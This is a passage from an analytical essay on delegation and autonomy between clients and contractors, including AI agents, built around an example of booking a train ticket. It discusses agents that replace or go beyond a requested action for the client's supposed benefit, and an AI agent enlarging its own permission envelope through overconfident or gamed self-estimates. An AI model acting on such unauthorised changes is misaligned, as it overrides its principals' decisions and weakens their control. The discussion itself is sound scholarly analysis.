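Bruno might pass the task to someone else. In their 1998 article, Castelfranchi and Falcone list "the possibility to subdelegate" as a separate dimension of delegation. This makes sense because a client who leaves the details of a task open doesn't necessarily allow the contractor to pass it on. Anna may say, "Choose any train you like, but please book it yourself." Or she may dictate every detail of the purchase without caring who carries it out. In Norman and Reed's notation, the first case is T_B α^B,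 where Bruno is responsible for acting himself, and the second is T_B α, where he is responsible for the action whoever performs it.

Suppose he asks Carla, a trainee, to buy the ticket. He is now both Anna's contractor and Carla's client. Anna relied on him because of her beliefs about his competence and intentions, but those beliefs give her no basis for relying on Carla. She may not know which train Carla is considering, or even that Carla exists. Partial and open delegation can produce a plan that neither client nor contractor knows in full, and sub-delegation can add people the first client doesn't know about.

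The task can also change as it is passed on. Anna asked for a ticket that gets her to Turin before 10:00. If Bruno asks Carla only for "a ticket to Turin on Thursday", Carla can do exactly what he asked and still buy a ticket that gets Anna there too late. Tomašev and colleagues describe the same danger in chains of AI agents. They use a term from the study of organisations, "zone of indifference", which means the range of instructions that someone carries out without critical thought. If every agent in a chain has a wide zone of indifference, a small misunderstanding at the start can pass through all of them.

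Changes of plan also have to pass along the chain. If the meeting is cancelled, Bruno no longer has a reason to adopt Anna's goal. But Carla adopted Bruno's goal, not Anna's, so she will keep looking for a ticket until he tells her to stop. If Bruno is on a flight, Anna may not know whom to call.

The two delegations can also be of different kinds. Suppose Bruno promises Anna a ticket and then notices that Carla is buying tickets for everyone on the project. He crosses Anna's off his list and says nothing. Anna's delegation to Bruno is strict, but his delegation to Carla is weak. If Carla changes her mind, she has broken no promise to either of them, but Bruno has broken his promise to Anna. Anna's contract therefore lets her complain to Bruno, but it doesn't ensure that the people he relies on are also bound by a promise.

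Castelfranchi and Falcone's definitions of beliefs, goals and commitments don't settle what Bruno may lawfully hand to Carla. Tomašev and colleagues treat this as a question of authority. Under their principle of privilege attenuation, a contractor that passes on part of a task may pass on only the permissions needed for that part. For example, Bruno should give Carla a single-use payment code with a 40-euro limit, not the password to the travel account. If someone tricks Carla or steals the code, the damage stays small. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest "meta-permissions", which determine what permissions a contractor may grant to others. These matter because an agent that can use a payment account competently may still be a poor judge of whom to trust with one.

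Tomašev and colleagues hold that a contractor remains answerable for the whole task, even if a subcontractor is at fault. If Anna delegates to Bruno and he delegates to Carla, Anna can hold Bruno liable for Carla's mistake, and he can seek compensation from Carla under their agreement. Bruno also has to check Carla's work and give Anna a signed report. Anna monitors how well Bruno checks, rather than monitoring Carla directly. The signature proves that the report came from Bruno and hasn't been altered, but not that he checked carefully, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify the contractor's methods of checking.

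In long chains this may still leave nobody clearly responsible, so Tomašev and colleagues add "liability firebreaks". At a firebreak, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human client for renewed authority. Anna would then know whom to hold responsible for a wrong ticket, though she might rather have the right ticket than compensation. The framework is a design proposal, and they don't test whether agents in a working market would accept such terms. They note that A2A, an existing protocol for communication between agents, lets a client accept a task as complete without further verification.

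### Limits on condition, time and depth

Software can enforce some limits on delegation whenever an agent tries to use a resource. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, propose a system of this kind for companies whose AI agents act for employees and pass work to other agents. They distinguish full delegation, which has no restrictions, from several limited types:

- Scoped delegation covers only some of the client's actions or resources.
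- Conditional delegation is valid only in certain circumstances, such as inside the company network.
- Temporal delegation is valid only for a certain time.
- Depth-bounded delegation may pass through at most K further links. With K = 0 the contractor can't pass it on, and with K = 1 it can do so once.
- Group delegation needs the approval of several people.

Suppose that Bruno and Carla are now AI agents. Anna could let Bruno use the travel account until 20:00 and set K = 1, so that he can involve Carla but Carla can't involve anyone else. The system keeps a graph of who has delegated to whom. Writing x for an agent, r for a kind of access, o for a resource and u for a person, the main guarantee that Ibrahim and Li prove is, in simplified form:

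Allowed(x, r, o) → ∃u [Perm(u, r, o) ∧ Chain(u, x) ∧ Scope(x, o)]

An agent has access to a resource only if some person has that access, a chain of currently valid delegations leads from that person to the agent, and the agent is working in a part of the organisation to which the resource belongs. If Anna withdraws her delegation to Bruno, Carla also loses access, unless another chain supports it. When the meeting is cancelled, Anna can stop Carla from using the account even if Bruno never passes on the message. Carla may still have the goal of buying a ticket, but she can't pay for it from the account.

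The proof covers chains of any length. Ibrahim and Li leave the depth limit out of their core model and explain how to add it, with a separate relation for each level up to K. They also let each organisation define when one scope is narrower than another. In the basic model, a link from Anna to Bruno doesn't itself record whether he may only view bookings or also change them. If Anna has both permissions, she needs an extra condition or a suitable choice of scope to give him only one.

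Their conditional delegation resembles "if q, do it", but the condition determines when someone may act, whereas q determines when they should. If Anna tells Bruno to buy a coach ticket if the train is cancelled, he should buy one when that happens. If she lets him use the account only before 20:00, he can respect the condition by doing nothing. The authorisation system also tests the condition, so Bruno has none of the discretion that Falcone and Castelfranchi's contractor has in testing q. A condition such as "if it is the case" would be useless here because the system needs something definite to evaluate.

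Ibrahim and Li measured how long these checks take on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to about 786,000 recorded relations. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds even in the largest case, although the average time was up to 2.2 times as long as without the added agent rules. This suggests that the checks are fast enough for a company to test permissions at every access. Ibrahim and Li didn't examine whether people set sensible limits.

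Tomašev and colleagues cite Castelfranchi and Falcone's 1998 article when they introduce delegation as more than splitting up a task. They also cite a 2002 paper by Falcone and Castelfranchi on degrees of autonomy, but draw on other work, including research on human organisations, for responsibility and authority. Ibrahim and Li don't cite Castelfranchi and Falcone. They start from contract law, where delegation transfers a duty, and from earlier logics of authorisation. They cite Tomašev and colleagues' work and consider it complementary because it covers when and to whom an agent should delegate, whereas theirs enforces a delegation that someone has already made.

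Permission checks can't replace the other kinds of control. They apply only when an agent tries to use a resource through the system, so they wouldn't stop Carla from paying with an account the company doesn't manage. They also don't test whether she has done the task. She could have a valid chain back to Anna, stay within the time limit and still buy a ticket for the afternoon train.

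## How delegation determines an assistant's discretion

How much Bruno may decide about Anna's ticket depends on how fully she specifies it, who checks it and who chooses the moment to buy. In their 1999 paper, Falcone and Castelfranchi combine these influences in the theory's central claim about autonomy. A contractor is more autonomous of the client, regarding a task:

- the more open the delegation is, so that the client specifies less of the task;
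- the more control the client gives up or hands to the contractor; or
- the more decisions the client delegates.

Under their definition, Bruno has discretion if some decision is delegated to him, and otherwise he has none. According to the claim, he can also have more or less discretion, because she can leave him one decision or several.

Open tasks usually come with delegated decisions, but Anna can specify the exact seat and still let Bruno decide when to buy the ticket. Control matters even when it doesn't change his options. If Anna lets Bruno choose any train, his choice is final unless she checks the ticket, in which case she can send him back to exchange it.

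The claim doesn't cover control that the client hands to a third agent. If the accounts department, rather than Anna, reads the ticket, Bruno may be more autonomous from Anna without being freer overall, because he still has to satisfy the department.

### Executive, planning and goal autonomy

Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish three kinds of autonomy by what the contractor may decide. With executive autonomy, it may only carry out a plan the client has completely specified, as when Bruno buys the seat Anna named. With planning autonomy, it may choose its own plan for reaching the client's goal, as when Bruno picks the train. With goal autonomy, it may have or find goals of its own.

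They then set aside goal autonomy and the conflicts it could cause. If the contractor works only towards the client's goal, differences in its autonomy come from what the client has left to it, and these are the differences they want to describe. This simplification matters more as delegation becomes more open. Suppose Bruno collects loyalty points for himself, and only the 8:00 train earns them. If Anna has named the 6:40, he can get the points only by disobeying her. If she has let him choose the train, he can pick the 8:00 for his own benefit and still do what she asked.

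In *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy*, Pianca and Santucci (2022) called choosing one's own final goals "full autonomy" and considered it hypothetical for machines. They also described robots that are given a very general goal by their programmers, such as being curious, and then discover and select their own tasks. It is hard to say whether these robots have planning autonomy or goal autonomy, because one could call the tasks steps in a plan for satisfying curiosity or goals the robots have found for themselves. The same difficulty arises if Anna tells Bruno to "look after my travel this year" and he decides which conferences she should attend.

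Autonomy can also mean self-sufficiency. In this sense, the less Bruno depends on Anna for the resources he needs for the task, the more autonomous he is. If she lets him choose any transport but he has to come to her desk for her bank card, he has planning autonomy but is not self-sufficient. If he has the company's travel account but has been told to book one particular seat, he is self-sufficient but has only executive autonomy.

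Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, therefore call autonomy relational. An agent is autonomous from another agent, or from the environment, with respect to a resource and a goal. They add that belonging to an organisation limits an agent's autonomy but can also increase it by giving the agent powers and resources. The company's rules may forbid Bruno from buying certain tickets, while its account lets him buy others he couldn't pay for himself.

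### Counting Bruno's options

Counting options in an example with invented numbers shows what "more open" can mean, though Falcone and Castelfranchi don't propose this measure. Suppose four trains reach Turin before 10:00, leaving at 6:40, 7:00, 7:15 and 8:00, each with first and second class. Anna could also get there in time on either of two coaches, in a hire car or in a colleague's car. We can count each combination of train and class as one option.

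- If Anna names a second-class seat on the 6:40, Bruno has 1 option.
- If she allows any of the four trains in either class, he has 4 × 2 = 8.
- If she allows any transport, he has 8 + 4 = 12.

The three requests are nested. If she allows any train, Bruno may still buy whatever the named-seat request permits, and if she allows any transport, he may still buy whatever the any-train request permits. Let O(D) be the set of options that a delegation D leaves him. We can then say that D₂ leaves at least as much discretion over the purchase as D₁ when O(D₁) ⊆ O(D₂).

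Now compare two other requests:

O("first class, any train") = {6:40 first, 7:00 first, 7:15 first, 8:00 first}

O("the 7:00 train, either class") = {7:00 first, 7:00 second}

The two sets share only a first-class ticket for the 7:00, so neither contains the other. If Anna switches from one request to the other, Bruno gains one choice and loses another.

If we compare the discretion Anna's two requests leave by counting options, the result depends on what we count as one option. If each combination of train and class is one option, "first class, any train" leaves four and "the 7:00 train, either class" leaves two. Now suppose each train has two free seats in first class, and the 7:00 has 50 in second. If each free seat is one option, the first request leaves 4 × 2 = 8 and the second leaves 2 + 50 = 52. The ranking can't reverse like this when one set of options contains the other, because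 a finite set has at least as many members as any part of it, however finely we divide the options.

Containment therefore gives a partial order, in which some pairs of delegations are unranked, and including control and timing leaves more pairs unranked. For example, Anna could let Bruno take any train but check the ticket herself, or she could specify the 6:40 and let him check the ticket and decide when to buy it. Bruno has more autonomy over the choice of train in the first case, but less over checking and timing. Falcone and Castelfranchi don't say how to weigh the three influences against each other, so their claim ranks two delegations only if one gives the contractor at least as much autonomy in all three respects.

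A scale of autonomy would need those weights. Pianca and Santucci find that attempts to define levels of autonomy have usually been subjective and rather arbitrary. They discuss a zero-to-ten scale for unmanned systems, on which a machine reaches higher levels partly by interacting less with people. Bruno would do well on that criterion if he bought the seat Anna named without contacting her again, even though she left him no choice of ticket.

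Containment can show that one request allows more options than another without showing that the difference matters. If Anna also allows Bruno to send her on foot, he has a thirteenth option, provided she leaves several days early. This formally gives him more freedom, but he would not use the extra option.

### Granted discretion and available options

Suppose a strike stops every train except the 7:15, while the coaches and cars are unaffected. The number of options Anna grants stays the same, but the number Bruno can use falls:

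| Anna's request | Options she grants | Options left by the strike |
|---|---:|---:|
| The named seat on the 6:40 | 1 | 0 |
| The 7:00 train, either class | 2 | 0 |
| First class, any train | 4 | 1 |
| Any train, either class | 8 | 2 |
| Any transport | 12 | 6 |

The strike leaves Bruno fewer options that morning than Anna granted him, but she hasn't taken any discretion away. If the railway calls off the strike, he can again choose among all the options she granted without asking her. In the terms of *Founding Autonomy*, he has become less autonomous from the environment, but his autonomy from Anna has not changed.

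The figures also illustrate Falcone and Castelfranchi's main reason for open delegation, which is that the client can't foresee such changes. If Anna has allowed any form of transport, Bruno can still use a coach without waking her.

Requiring approval also makes it harder to measure discretion by counting options. Suppose Anna tells Bruno to pick any train in either class but show her his choice before he pays. He can propose any of eight tickets but can't buy one without her approval. He still effectively chooses if she accepts any ticket that arrives on time, but he does little more than supply a list if she compares all eight herself.

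If she instead tells him to buy any second-class ticket without asking, he has four options rather than eight, but his choice among them is final. The central claim provides no ranking of the two arrangements, because the one that requires approval is more open but the other gives Anna less control. That seems reasonable, since a contractor who dislikes interruptions and one who wants a wide choice could sensibly prefer different arrangements.

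Weak delegation causes more trouble for the claim. If Anna silently counts on Bruno to make one exact purchase and plans to read the ticket when it arrives, the tests of openness and control should give him very little autonomy. Yet Falcone and Castelfranchi count his action as fully autonomous because she has asked him for nothing, which also means she has granted him no discretion.

The same can happen in mild delegation. If Anna writes "6:40" on the invitation before leaving it by the printer, she influences Bruno's decision without delegating it to him. He will probably choose the 6:40 train, but he can choose another without exceeding any permission from her.

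The central claim therefore works best for strict delegation, where the client's specification binds the contractor. In 2001, Falcone and Castelfranchi counted the strength of the interaction as a separate influence. This allows for Bruno's greater freedom in the other cases, but it doesn't mean Anna gave him that freedom.

### Trust in separate abilities

How does Anna decide what to leave to Bruno? Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that an overall judgement of whether he is trustworthy isn't enough. They claim that "articulated trust", meaning trust in his separate abilities, determines the level and kind of delegation. Applied to the ticket, the abilities they list could lead to decisions like these:

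| Ability | What Anna leaves to Bruno if she trusts it | What she might do if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Finding or building a plan | The search for trains and connections | Give him a list of suitable trains |
| Choosing between plans | The choice of train | Ask him to send her the alternatives |
| Keeping to a plan | The timing of the purchase | Set a deadline and ask for confirmation |
| Obtaining what the plan requires | The means of payment | Give him a single-use payment code |
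| Checking his own work | The final check | Read the ticket herself |

Suppose Anna knows that Bruno is excellent at finding connections but often confuses dates. She then has good reason to let him choose the train but check the date herself. A single score for his trustworthiness would hide this difference, and she might specify the train unnecessarily or fail to check the date.

Castelfranchi and Falcone object to reducing trust to a probability of success, partly because doubts about competence and doubts about willingness call for different precautions. Suppose Anna thinks Bruno has a 70 per cent chance of finding the cheapest fare, and would give the same figure whichever doubt she had. If she doubts that he understands the fare rules, she can name the fare. If she thinks he understands them but may not bother to search, she can ask him to report what he compared.

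Trust explains part of how a client divides decisions with a contractor, but the client's preferences and alternatives also matter. Anna may trust Bruno completely and still name seat 12 because she wants to sit beside a colleague. She may also leave him a decision she doubts he will make well, because she will be on a flight when he has to make it and nobody else can. Falcone and Castelfranchi therefore go too far when they say that a client keeps the planning or the control "precisely" because it trusts some of the contractor's abilities and not others.

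Castelfranchi and Falcone presented this as an outline in 1999. They said the theories of trust and delegation still needed merging, and that a fuller account should describe how levels of delegation change with intermediate results. For example, if Bruno sends Anna two tickets with the right date, she may stop checking the date while still approving the fare. If he then sends her one for the wrong day, she can start checking again while still letting him choose the train.

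### A decision without degrees

Castelfranchi and Falcone held in 2000 and 2002 that the decision to delegate has no degrees. Yet in 1998 they had based autonomy on "different kinds and levels of delegation", and they kept the word "levels" in the title of their 1999 paper.

The statements are compatible if the decision is whether to rely on the contractor for a particular task and the levels describe how much that task leaves to the contractor. Anna either relies on Bruno to choose the train or she doesn't. If she relies on him only to list the trains, she has fully delegated a smaller task, the search, rather than half-delegated the choice.

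Castelfranchi and Falcone's account of the decision helps explain how yes-or-no decisions can produce levels. A client forms a degree of trust, estimates the risk and compares the result with a personal threshold for accepting risk. The following invented numbers apply this to three parts of the ticket task, using simple probabilities for the sake of illustration:

| Part of the task | Anna's confidence in Bruno | Confidence she requires | Does she leave it to him? |
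|---|---:|---:|---|
| Finding the trains | 95% | 90% | Yes |
| Choosing one | 80% | 70% | Yes |
| Checking the date | 60% | 90% | No |

A delegator's confidence in her assistant varies continuously, but she either leaves him a given part of the task or doesn't. With three parts, the search, the choice and the check, there are 2³ = 8 possible arrangements, from leaving him nothing to leaving him everything. These arrangements form a partial order. Leaving him the search and the choice is more than leaving him the search alone, but it can't be ranked against leaving him the search and the check, because each includes a part the other lacks.

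Small changes in trust can therefore have no effect or a large one. If Anna's confidence in his choice falls from 80 to 75 per cent, she still lets him choose, but if it falls to 69, she makes the choice herself.

Hedging is harder to describe without degrees of reliance. Suppose Anna asks Bruno for a ticket and also buys a refundable one in case he forgets. Most people would say she partly relies on him. But the 1999 conditions for relying on a contractor require her to have the goal of not achieving the task herself, so under them she hasn't delegated getting a ticket to him at all. One could say she has delegated getting a cheaper ticket, but that description is strained if his ticket would cost the same and she bought hers only because she wasn't quite sure of him. A theory that allowed partial reliance would fit this case better.

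### Delegation envelopes

Two formal proposals from 2026 treat discretion and autonomy in ways that can be compared with Castelfranchi and Falcone's. In one, *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) propose that organisations tell an AI agent in advance which actions it may take without approval, which they call its delegation envelope. The agent acts inside the envelope, asks at its boundary, and either refers the matter to a person or does nothing outside it.

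With X for the set of available actions, the envelope is:

D = {x ∈ X : σ(x) ∧ ε(x) ∧ π(x) ∧ ι(x)}

An action x is within the agent's discretion only if it fits what the client asked for (σ), rests on acceptable evidence (ε), follows a permitted method (π) and falls within the agent's authority (ι).

In Armesto and Kolb's example, an agent rebooks a work trip after a meeting moves. It must use the current travel policy and flight information less than 15 minutes old. It may act alone only on domestic trips, in the same cabin class, when the fare rises by no more than 200. Within those limits it may hold a fare and draft a message, but it may not buy the ticket without approval. An instruction to "rebook the trip" therefore gives it discretion over some steps but not others.

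Armesto and Kolb show that if an organisation makes the conditions stricter and leaves the available actions unchanged, the new envelope lies within the old one. This ranks the envelopes by containment, as in the ticket example. They also propose measuring an envelope's size relative to the space of possible actions. Any two envelopes can then be ranked numerically, but as with first-class seats and the 7:00 train, the ranking can depend on how one counts.

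Another of their measures, stability, compares the envelopes an agent derives from instructions that should mean the same or differ only slightly. It is one minus the expected share of actions on which the envelopes disagree, out of all the actions either allows. Suppose Anna means the same by "any early train" and "any train that arrives before ten". An AI agent takes the first to allow six options (three trains in two classes) and the second to allow eight (four trains in two classes). The readings disagree about 2 of the 8 options, so the stability for this one rewording is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Stability measures the kind of misunderstanding that Falcone and Castelfranchi describe when client and contractor read a specification differently.

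The three-way division is less exact than the formula suggests, because a set has only members and non-members, and the formula doesn't define a boundary region. Armesto and Kolb say the rebooking agent should ask about a fare increase near the cap, but an increase of 195 satisfies the written rule, so the agent may act under the formula. The organisation would have to add a margin, such as requiring the agent to ask about any increase between 180 and 200.

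Armesto and Kolb also define a probabilistic envelope, in which the agent may act if the probability that all four conditions hold is high enough for the severity of the action. An agent that is 95 per cent sure might hold a fare it can release but not pay for a ticket it can't return. This resembles Anna's thresholds, but in Castelfranchi and Falcone's account, the client's confidence in the contractor determines what the client leaves to it. If the AI agent estimates the probability itself, an overconfident agent gives itself a larger envelope. Armesto and Kolb acknowledge that such estimates can be badly calibrated or gamed. Their article reports no experiments, so their suggestion that envelope size and stability predict how well an agent works in practice remains untested.

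### Either autonomous or delegated

In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) defines "autonomous" in a way that rules out degrees of autonomy within delegation. An agent is delegated if a person or organisation holds an operative mandate over it, meaning a revocable authorisation to act on their behalf. Otherwise it is autonomous. Where its goals came from and who owns it don't matter. A self-driving car is therefore delegated when its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. Ferreira treats its ability to drive without help as a separate property, which both delegated and autonomous agents can have.

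Suppose Bruno is an AI agent. He is delegated in Ferreira's sense whether Anna names one seat or allows any transport, provided she can withdraw the task. Falcone and Castelfranchi would call him more autonomous with twelve options than with one. If Anna instead gave him the single task of buying the named seat, and no one kept the authority to call it off, Ferreira would classify him as autonomous even though he had no choice of ticket.

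These answers don't conflict, because they concern different properties. Ferreira asks whether anyone retains authority over the agent, while Falcone and Castelfranchi ask how much of a particular task a particular client lets the agent decide. If the company has given Bruno a revocable mandate to buy tickets, and Anna silently counts on him, he is a delegated agent in Ferreira's sense but still fully autonomous from Anna. His answerability to the company gives her no authority over him. To avoid confusion, one has to specify from whom he is autonomous and in what respect.

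Ferreira allows for differences in how much a delegated agent may do. When several parties impose firm limits, the agent may do only what all of them permit. If Anna allows any of four trains in either class but the company forbids first class, Bruno has four options rather than eight. His discretion depends on the company's rule as well as Anna's request, because she can't override that rule.

An agent may also use less discretion than it has. Ferreira defines "agency loss" as the difference in value, measured by the mandate, between the best action it allows and the action the agent chose. Suppose that, by that measure, the 7:15 is worth 10 to Anna and the 6:40 is worth 7. If Bruno wrongly believes that she allows only the 6:40 and buys that ticket, he stays within his authority, but Anna gets up earlier than she needed to and the agency loss is 10 − 7 = 3.

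## When the assistant does more, less or something other than asked

Bruno may also go beyond the discretion Anna gives him. Suppose she asks for a second-class ticket on the 6:40 and he buys one for the 7:15 because he thinks it will suit her better. Falcone and Castelfranchi classify this by its level of help, rather than treating it simply as disobedience. The levels depend on whether the task the contractor adopts for the client matches the delegated task, exceeds it, falls short of it or replaces it.

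### The levels of help

In their 1999 paper, Falcone and Castelfranchi define five levels:

- **Literal help:** the contractor adopts exactly what the client delegated.
- **Overhelp:** it goes beyond what the client delegated, without changing the client's plan.
- **Critical help:** it achieves the relevant results of the requested action, but changes the action.
- **Critical overhelp:** it does more than the client asked and also changes the action.
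- **Hypercritical help:** it adopts goals or interests of the client that the client did not take into account. In doing so, it neither performs the delegated action nor fully achieves the delegated results.

In 2000, Falcone and Castelfranchi also listed sub help among the mismatches between delegation and help. Cantucci, Falcone and Marini (2023), in *Redefining User Expectations*, define it as help that satisfies only a sub-goal of the delegated task. Their list of levels, which they credit to the 2001 article on adjustable autonomy, also includes critical sub help, in which the contractor satisfies only a sub-goal and changes the action too.

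Apart from hypercritical help, the levels combine two features: how much of the result the contractor adopts, and whether it keeps to the action the client named. Suppose Anna asks for the 6:40, and both she and Bruno understand that what matters is reaching Turin before 10:00:

| What Bruno adopts | He keeps to the purchase Anna named | He changes the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the result | Sub help: he reserves a seat on the 6:40 and leaves her to pay | Critical sub help: he buys a coach ticket to a town halfway, where she still has to find a train |
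| The whole result | Literal help: he buys the ticket for the 6:40 | Critical help: he buys a ticket for the 7:15, which also arrives in time |
| The whole result and more | Overhelp: he buys the ticket for the 6:40 and sends her directions from the station to the meeting | Critical overhelp: he buys a ticket for the 7:15 and sends the directions |

In an example of hypercritical help, Anna has a fever but insists on travelling to a meeting. Instead of buying her a ticket, Bruno arranges for her to join by video. *Redefining User Expectations* gives a more urgent example, in which a museum visitor wearing medical sensors asks a robot to plan a visit to a room with a Picasso. If her blood sugar drops, the robot might suggest a stop at the museum's bar, and if her heart rate looks abnormal, it might call a doctor.

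Critical sub help and hypercritical help can look alike because in both the contractor changes the action and achieves only part of the result. They differ in the contractor's goal. With the coach ticket, Bruno is still trying to get Anna to Turin, whereas with the video link he is protecting her health, which she had not considered.

The level also depends on what Anna delegated. If she had asked for any ticket that gets her to Turin before ten, buying the 7:15 would be literal help, since a more open request leaves Bruno fewer ways to depart from it. If she had asked for the 6:40 because she wanted to travel with a colleague, buying the 7:15 would not be critical help, because critical help must preserve the "relevant" results and travelling with the colleague is one of them. Bruno therefore has to know which results matter to her.

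*Redefining User Expectations* blurs the distinction between adopting part of a task and completing part of it. It counts a robot as giving sub help when the robot attempts literal help and fails but still achieves a sub-goal. If Bruno tries to buy the ticket but the payment system breaks down after he has reserved the seat, he has adopted the whole task and completed part of it. If he never meant to pay, he has adopted only part. Anna has an unpaid reservation in both cases, but if Bruno had promised to buy the ticket, he went back on his promise only in the second.

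### Why a good contractor may depart from the request

Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that a contractor sometimes has to oppose what the client expects or prescribes in order to be really helpful. Their premise is that the client knows only part of what is relevant, both about the domain and about the agents that could help, and may have some of it wrong. A request based on such knowledge can fail the client in several ways:

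- The contractor can't carry it out. The railway has cancelled the 6:40.
- It is useless or defeats its own purpose. Engineering work has slowed the 6:40, which now arrives at 10:20.
- It endangers the client's other goals. The fare would use up the travel budget Anna needs for a more important trip next week.
- There is a better way. The 7:15 is cheaper and still arrives in time.

The contractor may also be able to offer more than the client thought to ask for. In each case, Bruno can help only if he knows something about Anna's wider plan, because critical help, unlike literal help, requires him to understand why she made the request.

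The argument is convincing about the limits of Anna's knowledge, but it covers the limits of Bruno's less fully. He may know that the 7:15 is cheaper without knowing that a colleague is bringing Anna's slides on the 6:40. Her ignorance of trains gives him a reason to question the request, but it doesn't show that his alternative is better for her.

Falcone and Castelfranchi allow the contractor either to propose a different plan or to carry it out directly. These options need different justifications, as some invented numbers show. Suppose Bruno is 90 per cent sure that Anna would prefer the 7:15. If he is right, the change is worth 10 euros to her, and if he is wrong, it costs her 40. Compared with buying the 6:40, changing the ticket without asking is worth on average:

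0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 euros

If he asks first, she can reject a bad change. Let c be the cost to her of answering, also in euros. Asking is then worth:

0.9 × 10 − c = 9 − c

Asking is better whenever c is less than 4. A message at noon would barely disturb Anna, so Bruno should send it. If he would have to wake her at five in the morning, he may do better to decide alone. The argument for critical help therefore more often supports proposing a change than making one.

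Falcone and Castelfranchi concede that this kind of help, like open delegation, makes the contractor's behaviour less predictable. Even a good decision can therefore cause trouble. If Bruno often improves on Anna's requests, she has to read every ticket before she tells anyone when she'll arrive, and may lose the time she hoped to save by delegating.

### Conflicts between people who want the same thing

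When Bruno decides on the 7:15, Anna wants him to buy one ticket and he intends to buy a different one. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this a collaborative conflict, because he departs from her request for her benefit. They expect most such conflicts to disappear quickly, because Bruno means well, and Anna normally expects some initiative from him and has explicitly or implicitly entitled him to take it.

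Sometimes, however, the client objects. One reason is lack of coordination. Bruno may change his part of Anna's plan without considering the other actions in it, which may involve other people. Changing the train interferes with the plan if a colleague is waiting on the 6:40 with her slides. Overhelp can also be redundant, as when Bruno books a taxi in Turin after the organisers have sent a car.

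The two may also disagree about results. Bruno believes the 7:15 will get Anna to the meeting on time, but she believes it won't, because it was late on her last three trips. This is a conflict even if the train has since become punctual, because Falcone and Castelfranchi require only that the client believe the contractor's action will fail to produce the expected result. Better information could settle it. The missing slides are a different problem, since both may agree about when the train arrives.

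Finally, the client may object that the decision was not the contractor's to make. If Carla, the trainee, changes the train her manager chose, he may object even if the new one is cheaper, faster and convenient for everyone. Falcone and Castelfranchi connect this conflict with power, jobs and subordination, and say that it goes beyond their analysis of plans. That is a considerable omission for a theory of delegation, because Carla could understand her manager's travel plans perfectly and still not know whether she may change them.

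*A Cognitive Approach to Model Intelligent Collaboration in Human-Robot Interaction* (Cantucci and Falcone, 2023) classifies the client's reactions when a robot gives this sort of help. The client may misunderstand what the robot is doing, or doubt that it is acting for the client's benefit rather than for its own goals or someone else's. The client may also find the behaviour unacceptable, or refuse the help because the robot isn't entitled to protect the interests in question. Cantucci and Falcone want robots to explain themselves to deal with at least the misunderstandings and doubts.

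An explanation can help with those. If Bruno says the 6:40 is running late, Anna can see why he changed it and check whether this is true. But if she thinks her sleep, budget or health is none of his business, a detailed account of how he weighed them may annoy her more.

### What the contractor is entitled to do

For Falcone and Castelfranchi, Bruno's entitlement to do a task depends on Anna's known commitment not to oppose it or be astonished by it. Anna can hardly promise not to feel surprised, so the commitment not to be astonished makes more sense as a promise not to treat the purchase as one he had no right to make.

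Under the definition, Bruno is entitled to carry out τ, the task Anna delegated. When he gives critical help, he pursues a different task, τ′, which has the same relevant result but uses another action, and his entitlement to τ doesn't automatically extend to it. Falcone and Castelfranchi say that the contractor is normally entitled to give deeper help too, so they must assume some further understanding between client and contractor.

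Such an understanding can arise in several ways. Anna may say, "Change the train if you need to." Bruno may have changed her trains before and been thanked for it, so they both expect him to do it again. A job can also create one, as when everyone knows that the travel officer rebooks cancelled trains. But if Bruno only privately believes that Anna would approve of the 7:15, he isn't entitled to buy it in this sense, even if he is right.

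Being entitled to make one change doesn't entitle the assistant to make others. Anna may be happy for Bruno to replace a cancelled train but still object if he upgrades her to first class or tells the organisers that she is too ill to come. Hypercritical help is particularly hard to authorise in advance, because it serves interests the client has not considered. Anna could give Bruno general permission to look after her interests, but he would then have to judge which of them outweigh her explicit wishes.

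### Changing the delegation from either side

In *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent* (2001), an article on adjustable autonomy, Falcone and Castelfranchi use these mismatches to explain how delegations change. Adjustment is "bilateral" because both the client and the contractor can change the delegation, and "bidirectional" because either can enlarge or restrict the contractor's autonomy. Their *Tuning the Collaboration Level with Autonomous Agents* (2001) makes the same claims and stresses that the contractor's reasons for changing the delegation can be cooperative.

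The client adjusts the contractor's autonomy because of what Falcone and Castelfranchi call a crisis of trust, such as Anna's after Bruno buys a ticket for the wrong day. The contractor's reason is some disagreement with the trust it has received. It may have more or less confidence than the client in itself or in the external circumstances. These possibilities could lead Bruno to the following changes:

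| How Bruno's confidence differs from Anna's | In himself | In the circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | She wants to approve the fare, but he knows the fare rules well and books without asking | She wants hourly reports because of a strike, but he learns that the union has called it off and stops sending them |
| Lower | She leaves the fare to him, but he doesn't understand the new rules and asks her to choose | She expects a routine purchase, but he sees a forecast of heavy snow and asks her to confirm the route |

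In these examples, the more confident Bruno is, the more autonomy he takes. But lower confidence need not make him want less autonomy. If he is less confident than Anna that the 6:40 will run, he may want more freedom to choose another train rather than closer supervision.

He can also adjust his autonomy along several dimensions, taking more in one and less in another. He might replace the cancelled 6:40 train on his own initiative and then ask Anna to check the new ticket. Falcone and Castelfranchi call one of these dimensions "meta-autonomy", a contractor's initiative to start or restart negotiation. If Anna says, "Don't contact me about this again," she removes one way of changing the delegation, but he may still have all his choices about the train.

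A contractor can let the client down by taking less autonomy and handing back a decision, just as it can by taking too many decisions. Anna may have left the fare to Bruno because she'll be on a flight when he has to choose. If he sends her the alternatives and waits, the cheap seats may sell out before she lands.

Either Anna or Bruno can change the delegation. Her terms are a proposal until he accepts them, and he can answer that he'll get her to Turin but won't promise the 6:40. Once they agree, the terms fix what he may decide without checking with her, until they change them. The agreement doesn't guarantee that he will stay within those limits.

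Anna and Bruno also have less equal rights to change the terms than the word "bilateral" suggests. Anna can withdraw the choice of train by telling Bruno that she now wants the 6:40. Bruno has to ask for a choice she has withheld, unless an earlier understanding entitles him to take it. If he takes it without asking or having such an understanding, he exceeds his discretion, even if he has good reason to think it would help her. He is freer to decline a choice she has offered, although he can't make her take it back.

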